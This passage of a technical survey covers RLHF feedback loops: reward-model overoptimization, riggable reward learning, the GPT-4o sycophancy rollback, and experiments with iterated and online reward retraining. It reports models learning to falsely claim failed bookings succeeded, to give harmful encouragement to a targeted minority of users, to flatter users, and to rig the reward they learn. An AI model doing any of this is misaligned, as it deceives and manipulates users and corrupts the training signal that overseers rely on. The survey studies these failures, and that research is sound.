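Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran several rounds of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked with simulated users, collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained on them without a separate reward model. In one setting, a booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. Users disliked being told about it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

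The model also learned to treat users differently based on their background information. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave them that encouragement and behaved normally with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on safety tests but had little effect on the behavior. Using another language model to filter conversations helped more, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can find weaknesses in feedback during training, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how common those weaknesses are among real people.

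Over longer periods, people's tastes may move toward what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that developers retrain on the outputs users select, while the users' preferences drift toward the model's average output. Without outside data, any output with distinct features and a large enough initial advantage can take over completely and users come to prefer it, an outcome Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in".

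Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference distribution instead gives a single equilibrium that doesn't depend on the starting point. The proof may require a great deal of reference data. For example, if users' preferences are fixed and the largest possible reward gap gives an 88% chance of winning, the paper's general bound guarantees convergence only when less than about 0.7% of the training data comes from users' selections. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real systems might settle with much less reference data. Unlike the RLHF loop, this setup has no reward model.

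Not all influence on raters is harmful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) designs interfaces that encourage people to express preferences in the way the algorithm assumes, without changing what they value.

Once a policy can change people's preferences, "the best policy" becomes ambiguous. In *performative reinforcement learning*, both the environment and the reward can depend on the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods found only stable policies, and looks for the optimal one. But if the reward represents users' satisfaction, a policy can score well by making users easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too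 risk-averse to be practical.

### Learning a reward while acting on it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, examine an agent that plans ahead and knows that its actions will affect which reward function it learns. They define three properties of a learning process:

- It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it.
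- It is *unriggable* if no choice of policy changes the expected reward function that the agent will learn.
- It is *riggable* if some choice of policy does.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. For example, suppose a child will adopt whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor reward function.

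If the parents always agree, the child gets the same answer whichever one it asks, so the process is uninfluenceable. If their answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the child can't favor either career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", the process is riggable.

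Now suppose that asking the mother costs one unit, whichever reward function the child ends up with:

| Action | Value under the banker reward | Value under the doctor reward | Reward function learned | Value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father gives one more unit of reward than asking the mother under both reward functions. A child that maximizes the reward it will eventually have still asks the mother, because the choice of parent determines which reward function applies, and the child ends up with a reward of 9 by asking her and 1 by asking him.

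Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice, but that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions leads to one. In a simulation, an agent also avoided asking the parents, because both would have said doctor, and went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the correct reward.

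A dual controller with correct beliefs about a fixed reward doesn't have this problem. It can choose an informative comparison, but it can't expect the answer to move its beliefs in a direction it prefers unless its model of the raters is wrong. In the tone example, showing raters only hedged and plain responses leads to $w = 2$, and showing them only plain and overconfident ones leads to $w = -1$. A planner that wanted the highest final score would choose the first set, because an overconfident response would then score 4, while no response would score above zero with the second set.

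The standard RLHF loop is certainty-equivalent, meaning it optimizes the policy as if the current reward estimate were correct, so it doesn't plan to change what the reward model will learn. The policy can still distort the learned reward as a side effect. When people give feedback after the policy has had a chance to influence them, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the policy has a direct incentive to do so.

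### Why developers might accept a riggable process

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Avoiding this would require settling a great deal in advance, including the exact meaning of terms such as "asking" and "parent". As a remedy, they propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent can't affect that answer, but developers have to specify the default policy and work out what would have happened under it.

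Offline RLHF has a similar advantage, because the trained policy doesn't affect the comparisons. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that people who stay involved can fix a badly specified reward when the agent starts to exploit it, and offline RLHF loses this benefit. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent needed this kind of correction.

Accepting some riggability is therefore reasonable when the initial reward is likely to be wrong and the policy has little power over the people correcting it. This argument weakens as the policy becomes more persuasive. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

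### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

According to that account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that they may have contributed to the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated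 the effect of the ratings.

The account does show that user approval failed as a check on the update. Before launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. Its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. The training reward also included users' ratings, so a bias toward agreeable answers could affect both the model and the test of it.

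OpenAI describes frequent updates with new post-training, so ratings of the sycophantic model could have made the next reward signal more favorable to sycophancy, creating a self-reinforcing loop. But OpenAI doesn't say that ratings of this version trained a later one, and it withdrew the update within days. A single round of training on biased feedback is enough to explain the behavior, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis.

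Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt rates the responses, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Collecting more of these ratings would not remove the bias, but using independent raters might reduce it. To address the problem, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and decided to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

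## What have experiments with repeated reward retraining found?

It is hard to tell how much users' ratings contributed to the GPT-4o problem, partly because nobody can look up the true reward of a response. Researchers avoid this difficulty by replacing human raters with a gold reward model. They treat its scores as the true reward and use them to check a policy trained against a smaller reward model, as Coste and colleagues did in their ensemble tests.

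### One round of training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this setup. A gold model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The reward models trained on these labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

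$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The constant $a$ was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, so differences in $b$ account for most of the differences between their curves. When the team instead picked the best of $n$ samples, the formula was $d\,(a - b\,d)$. They fitted this second formula with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

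Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty helped less than expected. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They trained each reward model once, so their curves show how overoptimization develops but not whether new comparisons cure it.

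### Four rounds of training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeated the whole cycle four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. In each round, the gold model compared the responses that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They used eight random seeds for every variant except one, which had four.

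The experiment used $\beta = 0.0001$, so the penalty was only 0.02 for a policy that had moved 200 nats from the reference. This did little to restrain the policy, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of retraining alone.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference kept positive gold scores even at that distance. The learned reward also tracked the gold reward more closely with each round. For most variants the gains became small after three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization.

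The average scores don't show all of the remaining mismatch between the learned and gold rewards. When the team compared the full distributions of the two rewards, they diverged again in every round as the policy moved far from the reference. High-scoring responses influence training most, so errors in their scores can matter even when the averages agree.

The team varied three decisions that any iterated system has to make:

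| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All rounds, an equally small sample from all rounds, or the latest round | Using all rounds was clearly best, and the sample did slightly better than the latest round |
| Which reward to maximize | The latest reward model, the average or minimum of all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; with larger ones, the average and minimum came close to pooling the comparisons |
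| Where to start the policy | The reference, the previous policy, or a blend of the previous policy and its own starting point | The reference was most reliable |

Fresh comparisons helped even when the dataset didn't grow. The variant that used only the latest round's comparisons had 1,000 of them in round four, as in round one, but its policy no longer collapsed.

The reason pooling helped is less certain. By round four, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons and the other two had 1,000 each. The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from the number of comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues also suggest. They did not test 4,000 comparisons of the reference policy's responses, which would have shown how much an offline team could gain by buying the same number of labels.

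Policies that started each round from the previous policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies trained on the same kind of data but restarted from the reference improved every time. The team attributes the failure to falling entropy, meaning that long training had made the policy's responses less varied. Blending the policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

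### An interpretation in terms of excitation

One way to interpret these results is through persistent excitation, though Wolf and colleagues did not measure how much information their comparisons contained.

The reference policy's responses vary little in the features that the optimized policy later exaggerates, so the first reward model has to extrapolate. The overoptimized policy then produces exaggerated responses, and comparing them provides data that correct the first model's errors when the next one is trained. Bursting in adaptive control is similar, since the violent inputs produce the data that correct the estimates. The first retraining would help most because the largest errors produce the most obvious failures, while a small error may never push the policy far enough to be detected.

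Comparisons provide little information when the two responses in each pair are too similar. This could explain why policies that continued from an overoptimized one did not recover. But low entropy can also prevent recovery when the reward model is accurate, because PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy samples. Training a fresh policy against the last reward model from a run that did not recover would help distinguish these explanations. If the fresh policy did well, the comparisons contained enough information and the old policy failed to use it.

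Both responses in a comparison can also come to share a bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), later rounds of retraining reduced a bias that RLHF had amplified, but they also lowered the win rate. In most of the new pairs, both responses had the bias.

### Online training with 20,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated their models much more often, after every 64 comparisons, or about 310 times by 20,000 labels. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They simulated the raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They sampled each choice using Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the response with the lower score was sometimes chosen. They had 200,000 training prompts, on topics from writing to mathematics, and measured how often the simulated rater preferred the trained policy's answers to the supervised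 model's on 1,000 other prompts.

One study compared offline, iterated and online RLHF with a fourth method that adds exploration to online RLHF. The 16 responses sampled for each prompt make 120 possible pairs. The online method picks one of these pairs at random, while the exploring method uses the infomax rule. This rule picks the pair whose predicted win probability has the largest variance across the method's 100-member ensemble.

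Each member of the ensemble adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the comparisons. The trained network can cancel the random one where there are enough data, but elsewhere the members' estimates still differ. All the members share the same large language model, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

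The responses within the chosen pairs differ in substance. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

However, selection can only pick from responses the policy writes. The team sampled each token from the five most likely, so a response containing a less likely token could never appear among the 16.

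### Preventing collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse, which the team calls tanking. Stopping training before the decline or lowering the learning rate avoided this, but both gave worse results than the team's own solution, an *affirmative nudge*.

Let $p$ be the reward model's estimate of the chance that response $y$ beats the other response in its pair. Leaving out the KL term, the update to the policy's parameters is

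$$\Delta\theta = \big(p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, training gives equal weight to raising the probability of a response that is likely to win and lowering that of its opponent. For example, if the first response has a 70% chance of winning, the weights are $+0.2$ and $-0.2$. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to $+0.25$ and $-0.15$.

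A plausible reason this helps is that lowering one response's probability doesn't specify which text should replace it. Over many updates, some of the removed probability may go to bad text. The nudge makes training rely more on responses the policy has already written.

The KL term is also different, keeping the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of the usual fixed reference. The guarantees for greedy sampling depend on a lower bound on every response's probability, and that bound therefore doesn't apply here.

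### Which part of the gain came from exploration?

The exploring method used fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for offline RLHF. This tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and exploration. Asghari and colleagues say that each contributed enormously, but they give a figure only for their combined effect.

Their comparison of the online and exploring methods isolates the effect of exploration fairly well, because the two methods update the policy in the same way and differ mainly in how they choose pairs for the rater. The exploring method also has a more complex output network for its main reward estimate, but the team found that this network did not improve the other methods.

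The benefit of being online is harder to isolate. The online method uses fresh responses, but it also uses the nudge and trains the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 samples. The offline method trains the policy on random pairs without the nudge. The team tuned each method separately, which makes the comparison of complete systems fair, but the difference between them isn't due to fresh data alone.

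The paper also projects that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels offline. This 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. The team fitted both methods' win rates with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each method. If both methods had the same $b$, the saving would stay at tenfold however many labels developers bought. For it to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large with exploration as without.

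The offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the largest offline dataset contains. The formula also assumes that win rates keep rising toward 100%, which under the Bradley–Terry model would require the average reward advantage to grow without limit. The tenfold saving doesn't depend on either assumption.

### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Fresh labels cost money, so other researchers have tried to update the reward model using only the old ones. These methods can only change how the reward model uses existing labels or add labels that a model has guessed, so they provide no new information about what raters want.

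Lang and colleagues retrained the reward model using guessed labels, then retrained the policy. To guess the labels, they sampled ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If one group was large enough, they labeled a response from it as better than a response from outside it. In a test with human judges, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 55.1% to 57.4%.

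This method assumes that the policy's most common answer is the best one, which is often reasonable for factual questions. But in the earlier example, an unusual response is better than the plain and padded ones. The method would label that response as worse and strengthen the original error.

Ackermann and Ishida instead apply importance weighting to the comparisons they already have. They train the policy, refit the reward model with new importance weights, and continue training from the latest policy. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to judge a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries against reference summaries. The smaller model's win rate was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three such stages. Their version of Lang and colleagues' method averaged 57.1% on the same task, with large differences between seeds. On chatbot prompts, where they used one seed for each model,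 reweighting improved on PPO by only about three points.

The method also changes the KL penalty. After each stage, it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original reference. A single-seed test on summarization shows how much this matters:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value estimates and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference but keeping the original reward model | 67.5% |
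| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference, without changing the reward model, accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Weakening an ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

The weights are nearly equal. A pair's exact weight would be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the original one. These ratios vary enormously, so Ackermann and Ishida raise them to the power of 0.001. A ratio of $e^{100}$ then becomes $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. In the earlier example of an underestimated response, the exact weight of $6\times10^{-9}$ becomes 0.98. Nearly equal weights keep the method from discarding the old comparisons that could correct an underestimate, but the refitted reward model then hardly favors comparisons similar to the policy's responses.

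Raising the power to as much as 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. The main tests don't include a reward model refitted with equal weights, so it is uncertain how much the weighting contributed.

### A reward model that grades its own training data

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, go further and use the reward model itself to label the current policy's responses. They add an output that estimates the average reward for each prompt. Responses that score clearly above this estimate become positive examples, and those clearly below become negative ones. Training then pushes the two groups further apart. The method discards responses close to the estimate, but becomes less strict as training continues.

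The method raised a strong 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Continued training on existing preference data raised it to only 76.4%. With the policy frozen, the method reached 76.5%, so most of the improvement depended on a policy that kept changing. With a smaller policy, the method reached 76.7%, and freezing that policy lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

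Two simpler versions did much worse. Accuracy fell to about 69% when the team used the average reward of the sampled responses instead of a learned estimate. Training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave almost no improvement. Wang and colleagues explain that these two responses may be equally good, in which case training teaches the reward model to exaggerate superficial differences between them.

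Training with the improved reward model also produced a better policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, this policy won 33.9% of comparisons judged by another language model. The policy before reinforcement learning won 31.9%, and the one trained with the original reward model won 30.2%.

The gains are real but small, and the method can't be expected to correct mistakes the reward model makes confidently. If the reward model overrates padding, padded responses will score above the estimate and become positive examples. Asghari and colleagues' exploring method sends raters the pairs the reward model is least certain about, whereas Wang and colleagues train on the responses it is most certain about. They argue theoretically that the policy's responses expose the reward model's errors. This argument depends on the reward model's training loss responding to those errors,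 which may not happen for the most important ones because the same reward model supplies the labels.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) suggests that older data can stabilize repeated reward retraining. Over two rounds, training the reward model on a mixture of comparisons labeled by its original version and comparisons between the updated and previous policies produced a better policy than using either type alone.

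### Written feedback

Another way to save labels is to learn more from each one. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used a strong language model in the role of the expert, to score each response and explain its judgments in writing. A weaker model served as both the policy and the reward model, or grader.

They tested the method on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For comparison, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded responses. The table shows what share of that improvement each cheaper method achieved:

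| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback in training | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback added to its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Putting feedback in the prompt helped with stories, but for research plans it did no better than the original grader. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks.

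The written explanations seem to have helped. Ye and Benton trained another grader on the same number of expert scores but without explanations. Each retraining made it agree with the expert again, but within 200 training steps the policy had overoptimized against it. The grader trained on the full explanations was much more robust. It also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other grader produced only a number, which may explain part of the difference.

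This result also shows a limit of using absolute scores to correct overestimates. The expert's scores corrected the grader at each update, but the policy found new errors in the grader long before the next update. Absolute scores help only if updates are frequent enough or the grader generalizes well enough between them.

Ye and Benton derive a simple test of whether the policy is likely to improve. Let $A$ be the grader's score for a response minus its average score for that prompt. If a small training step changes each response's probability in proportion to $A$, the expert's average reward changes by approximately

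$$\Delta J \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\,A(x,y)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The policy should therefore improve when the grader's and expert's scores for the same prompt are positively correlated. Measuring this correlation well takes about 1,000 expert grades. It fell during training, and fell fastest for the least robust graders. Even so, the expert's reward sometimes fell when the correlation was positive, because the formula describes only a small step from the current policy.

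Ye and Benton tried having the expert explain responses on which the grader gave inconsistent scores, and ones on which it disagreed with the expert, but neither choice was better than random. This doesn't contradict Asghari and colleagues' result, because Ye and Benton selected only five or ten examples for a prompt and measured inconsistency by asking one grader repeatedly instead of comparing an ensemble trained on different assumptions.

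Their results support Wolf and colleagues' finding that overoptimization is hard to undo. After 350 steps of training, new feedback usually could not restore a prompted grader's agreement with the expert to its starting level. The prompted methods therefore used much of their budget to detect overoptimization early and choose among graders.

Training directly on the expert's scores also eventually made the policy's responses too similar, and Ye and Benton had to stop the training by hand. An accurate reward alone does not keep responses varied enough for the next batch of comparisons. However, they ran only one or two seeds per method, and the same method could overoptimize at quite different times in different runs.

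### Simulated raters and real ones

A gold reward model is a convenient substitute for human raters, but it leaves out several problems. Human raters' preferences can change, and they can become tired or careless. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, while real raters' choices may not.

If the policy produces text that the gold model overrates, the experiment counts this as an improvement. This is a particular concern when the policy moves far from the reference, because the gold model may also be extrapolating there. These experiments therefore test whether a small reward model can learn to imitate the larger gold model, not whether people would continue to judge the responses well.

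Most experiments ran for two to four rounds, and a slow drift like the one in adaptive control is unlikely to show up in so few. Asghari and colleagues made many more updates, but each was small and all relied on the same fixed rater.

Nie and colleagues describe a production loop that relied on real people. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The best results were an 8.8% increase in how widely people used the product and a 19.4% increase in how deeply they engaged. But the true quality of the responses is unknown, and engagement may rise for reasons that users would not endorse.

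The Meta team also filtered comparisons by the difference in length and in the number of emojis, so that the reward model would not rely too much on these superficial patterns in human preferences. Removing pairs that differ greatly in length leaves less evidence, as measured by the preference information matrix, about how much length should count. A reward model may then generalize badly if the policy's responses become much longer, so developers still need to monitor length separately.
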